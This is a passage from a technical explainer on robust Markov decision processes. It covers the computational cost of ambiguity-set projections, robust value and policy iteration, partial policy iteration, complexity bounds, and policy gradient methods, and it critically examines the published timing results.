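The budgets in the last column are in different units, so the same number does not imply the same level of caution. Pinsker's inequality allows a partial conversion, since a KL divergence of κ implies an L1 deviation of at most √(2κ). The KL set with budget 0.344 therefore lies inside the L1 set with budget 0.83, which has a worst case of 1.57, compared with 1.87 for the KL set. Ho and colleagues pair an L1 budget of 0.10 with a KL budget of 0.005 to put their experiments on a similar scale.

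### What the projections cost

The next table shows how computing time grows for each set. The L∞ row comes from Behzadian and colleagues, and the other robust rows come from Ho and colleagues. The last column gives the formula's value for all states, using base-2 logarithms and omitting constant factors, as in the earlier tables.

| Ambiguity set | One action | All states | Earlier best, all states | S = 1,000, A = 10 |
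|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary update) | S | AS² | | 10 million |
| Weighted L1 | S log S | AS² log S | AS³ log S | 100 million |
| Unweighted L∞ | S log S | AS² log(SA) | general solvers | 130 million |
| Weighted L2 | S² | AS³ | none listed | 10 billion |
| KL | S log A | AS² log A | ℓ²AS² | 33 million |
| Burg | S log A | AS² log A | none listed | 33 million |

In the KL row, ℓ is the number of the current round of value iteration, and the earlier method is first-order. The factor log A appears because more actions require more accurate projections.

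Except in the L∞ row, these formulas omit logarithms that depend on the accuracy and can be large. In the earlier case with R̄ = 100, ε = 0.01, κ = 0.1 and 10 actions, if the smallest nominal probability is 0.01, the bounds give 14 guesses for each state and up to 38 halvings for each KL projection. That is about 530 passes over the next states for each action, compared with one in an ordinary update. KL sets appear to need less computation than L1 sets in the table only because the table omits this factor. The computation still grows with S at the same rate as an ordinary update, which matters most in large problems.

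The exception is weighted L2, whose running time has an extra factor of S because the algorithm may have to go through all the states again on each piece of the path.

### Wasserstein sets

An analyst may have several estimates of the transition kernel, such as one from each hospital or year. A distributionally robust MDP keeps the differences between these estimates, which averaging them into a single p̄ would discard. Nature chooses a probability distribution over kernels, and this distribution must stay close to the one that gives each of the N estimates equal weight.

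The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Here that distance is measured between kernels, in the L1, L2 or L∞ norm, and not between states, so moving probability to a similar state counts as much as moving it to a very different one.

*Fast Bellman Updates for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* (Yu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) computes the update for such sets. Nature shifts each estimate p̂ⁱ to a new kernel pⁱ, and only the average of the new kernels affects the value. With the L1 norm, the average deviation of pⁱ from p̂ⁱ must be at most θ; with the L2 norm, the average squared deviation must be at most θ².

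The method is a projection inside a bisection, as before, with one more layer. All N estimates share the condition that their average value is at most β. Replacing that condition with a price α splits the projection into N separate problems:

minimise (deviation of p from p̂ⁱ) + α p·z

For L1, the solution moves all of a state's probability to the state with the lowest z if α times the difference between their z values exceeds 2, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For L2, the solution is the distribution closest to p̂ⁱ − αz/2, which existing algorithms can find quickly. An inner bisection finds α, and an outer one finds β.

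The L∞ version needs no bisection because it limits every entry of every estimate separately. The actions therefore share no budget, and the worst case for each can be computed on its own. In the sets of Behzadian and colleagues, by contrast, each action's largest deviation counts toward a shared budget.

| Norm | Time for one state, omitting accuracy terms |
|---|---|
| L1 | SA log S + NAS |
| L2 | NAS log S |
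| L∞ | AS(log S + N) |

Whether the separate estimates matter depends on the norm. Suppose the two estimates are (0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1) and (0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1), whose average is p̄. With an L∞ limit of 0.2, nature can lower the first from 2.9 to 2.1 and the second from 2.3 to 1.9, so the worst case is 2.0. Applying the same limit to the average alone gives 1.8. The results differ because the second estimate has no probability in state 1 for nature to remove.

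For L1, in contrast, only the average of the estimates, p̄, matters. To reduce a state's probability, nature can lower each estimate in proportion to the probability it assigns to that state, which uses no more budget than changing the average directly. The average kernels nature can reach therefore form the ordinary unweighted L1 set around p̄, and an algorithm for that set gives the same value without any dependence on N.

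### First-order methods

Bisection solves each update almost exactly before moving on to the next, while first-order methods save work by solving each update only approximately. In 2021, Julien Grand-Clément and Christian Kroer proposed a first-order method for s-rectangular sets with unweighted L2 or KL deviations, and another for Wasserstein sets.

These methods treat the update as a game between two players who adjust their choices gradually. The decision maker shifts some probability towards the actions that currently look better, and nature takes a small step towards lower values while staying within the ambiguity set. After a number of steps, the running averages of both choices approach a solution. The method then revises v and continues from where it stopped. Early rounds use few steps because v is still far from its final value, and later rounds use more.

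Ho and colleagues report that Grand-Clément and Kroer's method was faster than value iteration with commercial solvers. However, it becomes slow when high accuracy is required. Yu and colleagues give a running time for the Wasserstein version that grows as ε^−1.5, so an answer ten times as accurate takes about 32 times as long. Bisection needs only three or four more halvings for the same improvement. Yu and colleagues also say the method performs poorly when the discount factor is close to 1. Both groups were promoting rival algorithms, but the ε^−1.5 growth rate doesn't depend on how well the method is implemented.

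### Norm balls without the probability constraints

The fastest approach changes the problem. Suppose that nature may add any vector of changes to p̄ as long as its norm is at most κ, even if the result has negative entries or does not add up to 1. The inner problem then has a formula for its solution:

p̄·z − κ‖z‖*

where ‖z‖* is the dual norm, which is the largest entry in absolute value if the budget is in L1, and the ordinary Euclidean length if it is in L2. Computing it takes one pass over the states, so the update takes almost the same time as an ordinary one. The second term acts as a penalty on large values. Esther Derman, Matthieu Geist and Shie Mannor used this link between robustness and regularisation in 2021 to derive fast updates for s-rectangular sets.

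In the four-state example with an L1 budget of 0.8, the formula gives 2.6 − 0.8 × 4 = −0.6, although no outcome is worth less than 1. This value comes from the vector (−0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1), which is not a probability distribution because it has a negative entry and sums to 0.2. Requiring the entries to sum to 1, while still allowing negative ones, gives a better relaxation. Its worst case is 1.4, from (−0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5), compared with the true value of 1.6.

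This second relaxation is exact here for budgets of 0.4 or less, because state 1 has enough probability to transfer without any entry becoming negative. Relaxing the constraints therefore introduces little error when the budget is small compared with the nominal probabilities. The error is larger when many of these probabilities are close to zero, as in a problem where each action leads to only a few states.

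Ho and colleagues point out that the fast updates also need a small ambiguity set, with a size inversely proportional to √S. In the L2 formula, an error of e in every entry of v can change the penalty by γκ√S · e, so errors are sure to shrink from round to round only if γ(1 + κ√S) is less than 1. With 1,000 states and γ = 0.99, κ must be below about 0.0003.

When the iteration converges, the relaxed value is still safe. It can't exceed the true guaranteed return, because nature has more choices than in the original problem. This may be good enough for an analyst who needs a cautious policy quickly and whose uncertainty is small. But the method can't supply worst-case dynamics for a simulation or an audit, because the kernel that produces its value may not consist of probabilities. The projection methods take longer but return a valid transition kernel.

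## How long does it take to solve the whole decision problem?

An algorithm runs in rounds, each of which updates every state once, so the total time is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the time per round. The methods described so far shorten each round. The number of rounds depends mainly on the discount factor and on how much work the algorithm does between changes of policy.

### Robust value iteration

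Each round of robust value iteration is only guaranteed to reduce the largest error to γ times its previous value. Making the answer ten times as accurate can therefore take about 22 rounds when γ is 0.9, 230 when it is 0.99, and 2,300 when it is 0.999.

Much of this work has little effect on the result. Each round computes the worst case for every action in every state, including actions that the best policy will never use. In an inventory problem with 375 possible order sizes, most of these calculations are for orders that nobody would place.

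For ordinary MDPs, researchers have sped up value iteration by combining several recent estimates, but Ho and colleagues think it is unclear how to extend this to robust MDPs. The main alternative is to change the policy less often and evaluate each policy more thoroughly.

### Robust policy iteration

Robust policy iteration alternates between two steps:

1. **Evaluation:** compute the worst-case value of the current policy from every state.
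2. **Improvement:** perform one robust Bellman update with those values, and adopt the policy that attains the maximum in each state.

In an ordinary MDP, evaluation means solving S linear equations in S unknowns. In a robust MDP, the worst-case kernel and the values depend on each other. Iyengar's 2005 version of the method finds both at once with a large linear program.

For a weighted L1 set and a deterministic policy, the dual of the inner problem yields such a program:

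maximise Σₛ v(s)

subject to

- v(s) ≤ xₛ + Σᵢ p̄ₛᵢyₛᵢ − κλₛ for every state s
- xₛ + yₛᵢ ≤ rₛᵢ + γv(i) for every state s and next state i
- −λₛwₛᵢ ≤ yₛᵢ ≤ λₛwₛᵢ for every s and i, with λₛ ≥ 0

The constraints require each v(s) to be at most its worst-case update. Because the update is monotone, no v that satisfies the constraints can exceed the policy's true worst-case values, and the maximizing v equals them.

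This program has S² + 3S variables. With 1,000 states, it has about a million variables and three million constraints, and the algorithm must solve it again for every policy it evaluates. Ho and colleagues conclude that the method is practical only for small problems.

### Evaluation as an ordinary MDP

Ho and colleagues avoid the large program by using the fact that, for a fixed policy π, nature's problem is itself an ordinary MDP. In each state s, nature's choice of a bundle of distributions α = (α₁, …, α_A) from 𝒫(s) determines the following:

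- **Next-state distribution:** Σₐ π(s,a) αₐ
- **Nature's reward:** −Σₐ π(s,a) αₐ·r(s,a)

The optimal values of this MDP are the policy's worst-case values with the sign reversed. Nature has infinitely many choices in each state, so an algorithm can't list them. A best choice still exists because the sets of choices are closed and bounded and the rewards are linear in α. The methods for the inner problem find it when budgets are separate, and the search over the penalty λ described earlier finds it when they are shared.

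Any standard MDP algorithm can now evaluate the policy. One option is policy iteration over nature's choices, which solves the linear equations for the current transition kernel, finds the worst-case distributions for the resulting values, and repeats until the kernel stops changing.

A machine that is either working or broken illustrates the difference in speed. It earns 1 for each step it starts in the working state, and γ is 0.995. In each step, a working machine breaks down with nominal probability 0.1, and a broken one is repaired with nominal probability 0.5. With unweighted L1 budgets of 0.1 in the working state and 0.2 in the broken state, nature can raise the breakdown probability to 0.15 and lower the repair probability to 0.4.

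| Kernel | Value when working | Value when broken |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 166.9 | 165.3 |
| Worst case | 145.9 | 144.1 |

Nature first solves two equations for the nominal kernel. The working state has the higher value, so nature makes breakdowns as likely and repairs as unlikely as the budgets allow. Solving the equations again with the new kernel gives the second row. The working state still has the higher value, so the kernel no longer changes and the evaluation is exact. Value iteration starting from zero would need about 1,900 rounds to get within 0.01 of these values.

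Solving the linear equations takes time proportional to S³. When all weights differ, a full s-rectangular update takes time proportional to S³A log(SA). The published bound has A² instead of A, but the paper's bound for a single state implies A. After each linear solve, nature must also recompute its worst-case distributions, but only for actions that the policy uses, so a deterministic policy requires solving one inner problem per state instead of A.

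### Why simple alternation can cycle

Evaluation produces a worst-case kernel, so a natural shortcut is to improve the policy by solving an ordinary MDP with that kernel. This avoids the computationally intensive robust update, but it can fail. Ho and colleagues cite 1993 work by Anne Condon in which several natural variants of policy iteration loop forever on some inputs.

The two-action example from the section on bisection shows how this can happen. Suppose each action has its own budget of 0.8 and the evaluation leaves unused actions at their nominal probabilities, since they don't affect the current policy. The table gives each action's value under the resulting kernel.

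| Current policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Best reply to this kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | switch to action 2 |
| Always action 2 | 2.6 | 1.3 | switch to action 1 |

The algorithm switches back and forth forever. A robust improvement step compares the two worst cases, 1.6 and 1.3, and stays with action 1. If the actions share the budget, the shortcut also cycles and misses the optimal policy, which chooses each action with equal probability and guarantees 1.85.

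Errors in evaluation also cause trouble, even when the improvement step is robust. If every computed value is within ε of the truth, the next policy can be worse than the current one by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ), according to the bound of Ho and colleagues. With γ = 0.995, this is 398ε.

Researchers proposed policy iteration with approximate evaluation for robust MDPs as early as 1973, but David Kaufman and Andrew Schaefer later questioned the convergence guarantees of the early versions. In 2013 they published robust modified policy iteration, which evaluates each policy with a fixed number of value iteration steps. Ho and colleagues believe it was the first such method with a sound convergence proof. The proof relies on starting with values above the optimum and on value iteration keeping them from falling too quickly. The method applies only to (s,a)-rectangular sets.

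### Partial policy iteration

Partial policy iteration, introduced by Ho and colleagues, allows any evaluation method and also covers s-rectangular sets. It controls the error by making each evaluation more accurate than the last:

1. Perform one robust Bellman update and adopt the resulting policy.
2. Run any MDP algorithm on nature's problem until another update with the policy fixed would change no value by more than (1 − γ)εₖ. The values are then within εₖ of the policy's true worst-case values.
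3. Stop if the policy is good enough. Otherwise reduce the tolerance εₖ and return to step 1.

Early policies are usually poor, so evaluating them precisely would waste time.

To see why the tolerance must shrink, let gₖ be the largest amount by which the kth policy's worst-case value falls short of the optimum in any state. Ho and colleagues prove that

gₖ₊₁ ≤ γgₖ + 2γεₖ/(1 − γ)

The first term is the progress that exact policy iteration would make, and the second is the possible loss from evaluation errors. If ε stays fixed, the second term does not shrink, and the inequality allows a permanent shortfall of up to 2γε/(1 − γ)². With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, this is about 800.

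Now suppose that each tolerance is at most γᶜ times the previous one, for some c greater than 1. The errors then fade faster than the shortfall, and applying the inequality repeatedly gives

gₖ₊₁ ≤ γᵏ [ g₁ + 2ε₁ / ((1 − γᶜ⁻¹)(1 − γ)) ]

The policies therefore converge to the optimum at rate γ, although an individual policy may be worse than the one before it.

This guarantee is no better than the one for value iteration, and its constant can be large. With c = 2 and γ = 0.995, the second term in the brackets is 80,000 times ε₁. Any advantage over value iteration must come from needing fewer improvement steps in practice than the bound allows.

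In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues used a stopping test that measured only how much another robust Bellman update would change the values. Their proof assumed that the current policy was the best response to the latest values, but the algorithm chooses the policy using the previous values. The test in the published version also measures the change from an update with the policy fixed. The policy's distance from optimal is at most the sum of the two changes divided by 1 − γ.

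### Timing the updates

In their 2020 preprint, Ho and colleagues tested their algorithms against Gurobi 9.0 on two problems, both with a discount factor of 0.995.

In the **inventory management** problem, a retailer decides how much of one product to order while demand varies at random. The state is the stock level or backlog, and each action is an order size. The largest version has 1,000 states and up to 375 actions, and each action can lead to many next states.

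**Cart-pole.** A controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The researchers approximated the continuous positions and speeds with a finite set of states. There are only two actions, and each can lead to only a few next states.

In both problems, nature could use only transitions with positive nominal probability, which also makes the linear programs smaller. The results therefore do not measure how either approach performs when nature can move the system to any state.

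The first experiment updated every state 200 times, so that differences in the number of rounds could not affect the comparison. The unequal weights were proportional to how far each next state's value was from the average. All times are in seconds.

| Problem | Weights | States | Gurobi, (s,a) | Homotopy, (s,a) | Gurobi, s | Bisection, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | equal | 100 | 13.96 | 0.02 | 24.67 | 0.06 |
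| Inventory | unequal | 100 | 13.85 | 0.75 | 21.36 | 0.86 |
| Inventory | equal | 500 | 583.20 | 0.36 | 1,715.94 | 19.65 |
| Inventory | unequal | 500 | 440.35 | 20.69 | 655.00 | 36.24 |
| Inventory | equal | 1,000 | over 10,000 | 20.00 | over 10,000 | 51.97 |
| Inventory | unequal | 1,000 | 4,071.47 | 109.27 | 3,752.21 | 163.32 |
| Cart-pole | equal | 1,000 | 9.50 | 0.18 | 19.85 | 1.94 |
| Cart-pole | unequal | 1,000 | 12.70 | 1.93 | 32.80 | 1.90 |
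| Cart-pole | equal | 2,000 | 12.81 | 1.90 | 13.33 | 1.88 |
| Cart-pole | unequal | 2,000 | 12.04 | 2.03 | 13.08 | 1.95 |
| Cart-pole | equal | 4,000 | 23.39 | 1.91 | 23.29 | 1.76 |
| Cart-pole | unequal | 4,000 | 19.96 | 2.05 | 21.16 | 2.14 |

On the inventory problem, the specialised methods were 18 to 37 times faster than Gurobi with unequal weights. With equal weights, they were 87 to 1,620 times faster in the cases where Gurobi finished within the 10,000-second limit. On cart-pole, they were 6 to 53 times faster. Ho and colleagues describe the cart-pole speedup as about 10 to 20 times, but seven of the twelve ratios are below 10.

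The specialised methods take almost the same time on cart-pole with 4,000 states as with 2,000, which suggests that most of that time is fixed overhead. If so, these ratios understate their advantage on larger problems.

Both approaches compute the same updates on the same machine, and both run in parallel, so the comparison is like for like in that respect. But Ho and colleagues wrote and tested their own algorithms, and Gurobi is not the strongest competitor in every column. The ratio of 1,620 comes from an (s,a)-rectangular problem with equal weights, and the table leaves out the older sorting procedures for that case. No equivalent procedures were known for s-rectangular sets, so a general solver is a more appropriate baseline there.

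### Timing complete solutions

The second experiment measured how long three methods took to find an approximately optimal policy. All three used the fast updates, so the experiment isolates the effect of the iteration scheme. Times are in seconds, and "modified" refers to Kaufman and Schaefer's method.

| Problem | Weights | States | Value iteration, (s,a) | Modified, (s,a) | Partial, (s,a) | Value iteration, s | Partial, s |
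|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | equal | 100 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.52 | 0.15 |
| Inventory | unequal | 100 | 10.28 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 15.02 | 1.02 |
| Inventory | equal | 500 | 1.39 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 24.69 | 2.71 |
| Inventory | unequal | 500 | 140.53 | 5.69 | 2.11 | 276.63 | 16.76 |
| Inventory | equal | 1,000 | 8.65 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 217.90 | 13.98 |
| Inventory | unequal | 1,000 | 393.90 | 14.36 | 6.90 | 519.21 | 163.18 |
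| Cart-pole | equal | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Cart-pole | unequal | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Cart-pole | equal | 20,000 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 16.24 | 2.40 |
| Cart-pole | unequal | 20,000 | 6.37 | 3.22 | 0.62 | 28.50 | 9.30 |

Partial policy iteration was never slower than value iteration and was up to 73 times faster. This table does not support the advantage of "several orders of magnitude" claimed in the preprint's introduction. The largest speedups were on the (s,a)-rectangular inventory problem with unequal weights. An improvement step there must consider hundreds of order sizes, whereas evaluating a deterministic policy involves one order size per state. Evaluation saves less when there are only two actions, as in cart-pole.

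The comparison with Kaufman and Schaefer's method is less conclusive. Their method was faster than partial policy iteration on the two larger inventory problems with equal weights and slower elsewhere. It used 1,000 evaluation steps per policy throughout, and a tuned version might do better, since Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of this setting is not well understood. Neither table includes the older policy iteration with a large linear program, so we can't tell from them how slow it is.

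The required accuracy was moderate. The algorithms stopped once the policy was guaranteed to be within 40 of the optimal return for inventory and within 4 for cart-pole. In the largest inventory problem, average demand is 375 units per period and the margin is 0.6 per unit. Ignoring other costs and worst-case transitions, the return would be roughly 45,000, so an error of 40 is about 0.1% of it.

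### Was the speedup really four orders of magnitude?

Ho and colleagues conclude that their combined methods are up to four orders of magnitude faster than value iteration with Gurobi. They did not time that comparison directly in either experiment. But value iteration produces the same sequence of values whichever algorithm computes the updates, so multiplying the two speedups gives an estimate.

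| Problem with the largest or smallest combined gain | Faster updates | Fewer or cheaper rounds | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory, (s,a), equal weights, 500 states | 1,620 | 9.9 | about 16,000 |
| Inventory, s, equal weights, 100 states | 411 | 23.5 | about 9,600 |
| Inventory, (s,a), unequal weights, 1,000 states | 37 | 57 | about 2,100 |
| Inventory, s, unequal weights, 1,000 states | 23 | 3.2 | about 73 |
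| Cart-pole, (s,a), unequal weights, 1,000 states | 6.6 | 6.3 | about 41 |

The claim is therefore reasonable for the most favourable cases. In the first row, value iteration with Gurobi would take about 38 minutes, compared with 0.14 seconds for the new combination. But older sorting procedures would also have beaten Gurobi in this case. The homotopy method is needed mainly for unequal weights, where the combined speedup ranges from about 40 to 2,100 times on the problems that appear in both experiments.

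These products are only estimates, because some entries in the two experiments are hard to reconcile. On the (s,a)-rectangular inventory problem with 1,000 states and equal weights, 200 updates took 20 seconds, but a complete run of value iteration took 8.65 seconds, even though a complete run with γ = 0.995 would normally need more than 200 updates. Several cart-pole entries show the same pattern. The experiments may have used different starting values or had different overheads.

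In 2026, Ho and colleagues reported a similar advantage for their projection methods. They tested value iteration with these methods against a commercial solver and an existing specialised algorithm on synthetic and standard benchmark problems. They report solving s-rectangular problems with L1, L2 and divergence-based sets several orders of magnitude faster than the commercial solver, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving ordinary MDPs. Here too, the developers tested their own methods. Partial policy iteration could reduce the time further by using the same projections.

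### Bounds that do not depend on the accuracy

Value iteration approaches the optimal values without necessarily reaching them, so its running time depends on the accuracy required. Policy iteration with exact evaluation can stop at the optimum because there are only finitely many deterministic policies. But there are Aˢ of these policies, where the exponent is the number of states, so finiteness alone gives no useful limit on the running time.

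Strongly polynomial time is a useful standard. An algorithm meets it if its number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the rewards and probabilities have. The numbers it computes must also not become too long. Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor can be solved in strongly polynomial time.

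Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets*, extend Ye's approach to (s,a)-rectangular robust MDPs. They show that, for any closed and bounded sets, policy iteration with exact evaluation needs at most on the order of

SA · log(1 − γ) / log γ

rounds. The proof works by eliminating actions. In terms of rewards, let f(s,a) be how much worse the continuation after action a is than the continuation after the optimal action in state s, with each measured in its own worst case and at the optimal values. The argument then has four steps:

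1. A policy that takes action a in state s loses at least γf(s,a) there, compared with the optimum.
2. Its loss in any state is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest f among the actions it uses.
3. Each round of policy iteration multiplies the largest loss by at most γ. After enough rounds to make γᴸ smaller than 1 − γ, the loss is too small for any policy to be using the action that had the largest f.
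4. Every L rounds therefore eliminate at least one of the SA state-action pairs for good.

With γ = 0.99, L is 459. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, the bound is about 4.6 million rounds, which is far more than policy iteration normally needs.

This result counts rounds and assumes that another algorithm evaluates each policy exactly. Policy iteration for nature can perform this evaluation, but it is harder to analyse because nature chooses from a continuous set. Even an L1 set can have too many corners to eliminate one at a time.

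Asadi and colleagues instead track the gap between the cumulative probability that nature assigns to the worst next states and the cumulative probability that the optimal response assigns to them. The most damaging gap must at least halve within a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with S. For L1 and L∞ sets, the worst-case distributions are simple enough that each gap is a sum of the input numbers with small whole-number coefficients. Rounded to powers of two, such sums can take only about S log S different values, which limits how often a gap can halve. For a fixed discount factor, nature therefore needs at most on the order of S³ log² S rounds.

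Together, the two results prove that (s,a)-rectangular robust MDPs with L1 or L∞ sets have a strongly polynomial algorithm when the discount factor is fixed. The L1 result is new, and the L∞ result improves an earlier bound by a factor of S. The L1 sets here have equal weights, so the evaluation bound does not cover the weighted sets used with the homotopy method. The analysis also does not cover s-rectangular sets.

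In experiments with up to 256 states, Asadi and colleagues found that policy iteration needed at most a few dozen rounds on four standard kinds of problem. On a fifth kind, which they designed to be difficult, the number of rounds grew in proportion to S. The main results use γ = 0.5, which is much easier than the 0.995 in the earlier experiments, though tests with other discount factors showed similar trends. The team used exact fractions and counted rounds, so these results do not show how the method's running time compares with that of other methods.

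### Why exact L2 solutions are harder

For Lp sets with a whole number p greater than 1, including L2, the same paper gives evidence that exact solutions may be much harder to compute, even when the policy is fixed. Deciding whether a fixed policy's worst-case value reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of pth roots does.

For p = 2, the latter problem asks whether √a₁ + √a₂ + … + √aₙ is at least α, where all the numbers are integers. The sum can be so close to α that a computer may need a very large number of digits to tell them apart. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists has been an open question since 1976.

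In their proof, Asadi and colleagues build a small decision problem that computes a sum of square roots. Under an L2 limit, the worst-case average depends on the Euclidean length of the vector of next-state values, and this length is a square root. They create one state for each root and an initial state that averages them.

Practical algorithms can still solve L2 problems approximately. Value iteration with projections can come as close to the optimum as the user wants. The difficulty arises only when an algorithm must compare two numbers exactly, however close they are.

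### When the discount factor can vary

Ho and colleagues say in the partial policy iteration paper that value or policy iteration can solve rectangular robust MDPs in polynomial time, but this requires the discount factor γ to be fixed. If γ is 0.999999, which has only six decimal places, value iteration needs about 2.3 million rounds for each additional digit of accuracy. Adding another 9 to γ makes the input only one digit longer but multiplies the number of rounds by ten.

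A single linear program solves an ordinary MDP in polynomial time for any discount factor. The linear program for evaluating a fixed policy in a robust MDP does not extend to choosing the policy, because the action probabilities then become unknown too. The constraints multiply them by the unknown values v(i), so the program is no longer linear or convex.

In 2024, Julien Grand-Clément and Marek Petrik found the first convex formulation of the whole problem, for both (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets. Ho and colleagues say that this formulation could eventually lead to a proof of polynomial-time solvability. For now, it relies on exponentially large coefficients, which make it impractical to compute with.

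## How does gradient descent search for worst-case dynamics?

The methods described so far hold the value function fixed and find the worst distribution at each state. Gradient descent instead holds the policy fixed and adjusts the whole transition kernel. It calculates how the return responds to a small change in each probability, then moves all the probabilities slightly in the direction that lowers the return. This resembles reinforcement learning with transition probabilities as the actions, except that it doesn't need trial and error, because a computer can calculate every derivative exactly when there are finitely many states and the rewards are known.

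Faster methods exist for rectangular uncertainty sets. Gradient descent is more useful when the uncertainty is coupled across states, or when the transition kernel is too large to store as a table.

### The gradient for one state and action

Suppose that, after action a in state s, nature moves a tiny probability m from next state j to next state i. Each time the decision maker takes this action in this state, the expected continuation changes by m(zᵢ − zⱼ). Let n(s,a) be the expected number of such visits, where a visit t steps ahead counts as γ^t. To first order, the return changes by n(s,a) · m(zᵢ − zⱼ), so the gradient is

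∂R/∂pᵢ(s,a) = n(s,a) · zᵢ(s,a)

Here z uses the values of the current policy under the current kernel. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (Wang, Ho and Petrik, 2022) proves the same formula for costs, which nature maximises.

The machine from the previous section has γ = 0.995, a breakdown probability of 0.1 and a repair probability of 0.5. Starting from the working state, it makes 166.9 discounted visits to that state and 33.1 to the broken one. Being broken rather than working at the next step lowers discounted future reward by about 1.65.

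| Change | Predicted fall in return | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown probability up by 0.01 | 166.9 × 1.65 × 0.01 = 2.76 | 2.71 |
| Repair probability down by 0.01 | 33.1 × 1.65 × 0.01 = 0.55 | 0.56 |

The predictions are slightly off because the change also affects the visits and values, which the gradient treats as constant.

### Back to the inner problem

Close to the current kernel, the return is almost linear in the probabilities. Minimising this linear approximation over an (s,a)-rectangular set means minimising n(s,a) · p·z separately for each state and action. The visits n(s,a) determine how much the return falls, but multiplying by a positive number does not change which p minimises the product, so this is the inner problem again.

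Moving all the way to the minimum of the linear approximation is the same as one round of policy iteration for nature, and one round was enough to find the machine's exact worst case.

Gradient methods usually take smaller steps, because the linear approximation gets worse further from the current kernel. Projected gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient and then replaces the result with the nearest kernel in the ambiguity set. The Frank-Wolfe method minimises the linear approximation over the set and moves part of the way towards that minimiser.

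Both can stop at a stationary point, where no small allowed change lowers the return to first order. Because the return isn't convex in the kernel, such a point could be only a local minimum. But if the sets are convex and rectangular and the system can visit every state, it is the true worst case. Each distribution the policy uses then solves its inner problem, so the values satisfy the policy's robust Bellman equation, and that equation has only one solution. If the system never visits a state, n(s,a) is zero there and the gradient gives no information. Wang and colleagues therefore require every state to have a positive starting probability.

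### The double loop

Their algorithm, double-loop robust policy gradient, nests the search for a kernel inside a search for a policy:

1. **Inner loop:** take projected gradient steps on the kernel until the return is within a tolerance εₜ of the current policy's worst case.
2. **Outer step:** hold that kernel fixed, change the policy slightly in the direction that raises the return, and project it back onto valid action probabilities.
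3. Multiply the tolerance by γ or less and repeat. At the end, return the best policy found.

The outer step uses the gradient for a fixed kernel because the worst-case return has kinks where the worst-case kernel changes. In the two-action example from the section on bisection, the optimal policy, which chooses each action with probability one half, lies on such a kink. The convergence proof uses a smoothed version of the worst-case return and shows that a policy is nearly optimal wherever the gradient of this version is close to zero.

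Wang and colleagues prove that the outer loop needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ rounds to come within ε of the best guaranteed return, so ten times the accuracy can take 10,000 times as many rounds. This holds for any closed and bounded ambiguity set, provided that something solves the inner problem accurately enough. For convex rectangular sets, the inner loop can do so in at most

32γS³AD² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

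steps, where D limits how much more often the system can visit a state than start in it. With 100 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.6, ε = 0.01 and a uniform starting distribution, this bound exceeds 10¹⁸.

The two bounds also combine badly because the tolerance shrinks by a factor of γ each round, and the inner loop's bound grows with the inverse square of the tolerance. With γ = 0.9, the inner loop's bound is more than a billion times larger after 100 rounds than at the start.

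Actual runs are much shorter than these bounds suggest. On randomly generated problems of three sizes, with 50 instances of each, the error fell towards zero over successive rounds. The plots of this error don't give running times. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) compares the running time of the inner loop with that of the paper's own Frank-Wolfe method. Each method evaluated one fixed policy with 10 actions, a shared L1 budget in each state and γ = 0.6. Times are in seconds.

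| States | Projected gradient | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 28 |
| 200 | 427 | 209 |
| 300 | 1,887 | 697 |
| 400 | 5,328 | 1,120 |

Li and colleagues used a rule of thumb to stop the projected gradient method because its theoretical number of steps was too large to run in practice. They solved the subproblems for both gradient methods with Gurobi. With costs between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.6, value iteration for the fixed policy would reach an accuracy of 0.01 in 11 rounds. For L1 sets, the fast methods from the earlier sections can carry out each round, so there is little reason to use either gradient method on this kind of problem.

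### Faster rates and assumed oracles

Many related algorithms leave out the inner loop and assume an oracle, a procedure that supplies the worst case for any policy, so their published rates count only policy updates. Some oracles are simple formulas. In Yue Wang and Shaofeng Zou's model, for instance, with probability ρ nature replaces the next state with one of its choice. Nature always chooses the state with the lowest value, which adds the same constant to every action's value. Wang, Ho and Petrik prove that the problem is then an ordinary MDP with discount factor (1 − ρ)γ. Navdeep Kumar and coauthors propose another gradient method, but Ho and colleagues point out that it solves only a relaxation of the problem for norm-based sets.

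In *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) extend the double loop with mirror descent, which can measure step size by KL divergence instead of Euclidean distance. They report that their new inner loop for s-rectangular sets reduces the error by a constant factor per step, as value iteration does. This would remove the worst of the growth in the number of inner steps. They state that the outer loop needs only about 1/ε rounds, given an oracle.

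The outer rate can't hold in general when actions share a budget. The theorem requires each step size to be at least 1/(1 − γ) times the previous one, or at least 100 times when γ = 0.99. The paper calls this growth linear, but it is geometric. Steps this large soon move the policy entirely to whichever action is best against the latest kernel, and the previous section showed that this kind of alternation can cycle.

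This happens in the two-action example with a shared budget of 0.8 if the initial policy always takes action 1 and the first step is already this large. The best policy found then guarantees 1.6 instead of the optimal 1.85, even though the theorem's error bound falls to zero as the number of rounds grows. The slower guarantee from 2022 uses small steps and doesn't have this problem.

### Kernels with a few parameters

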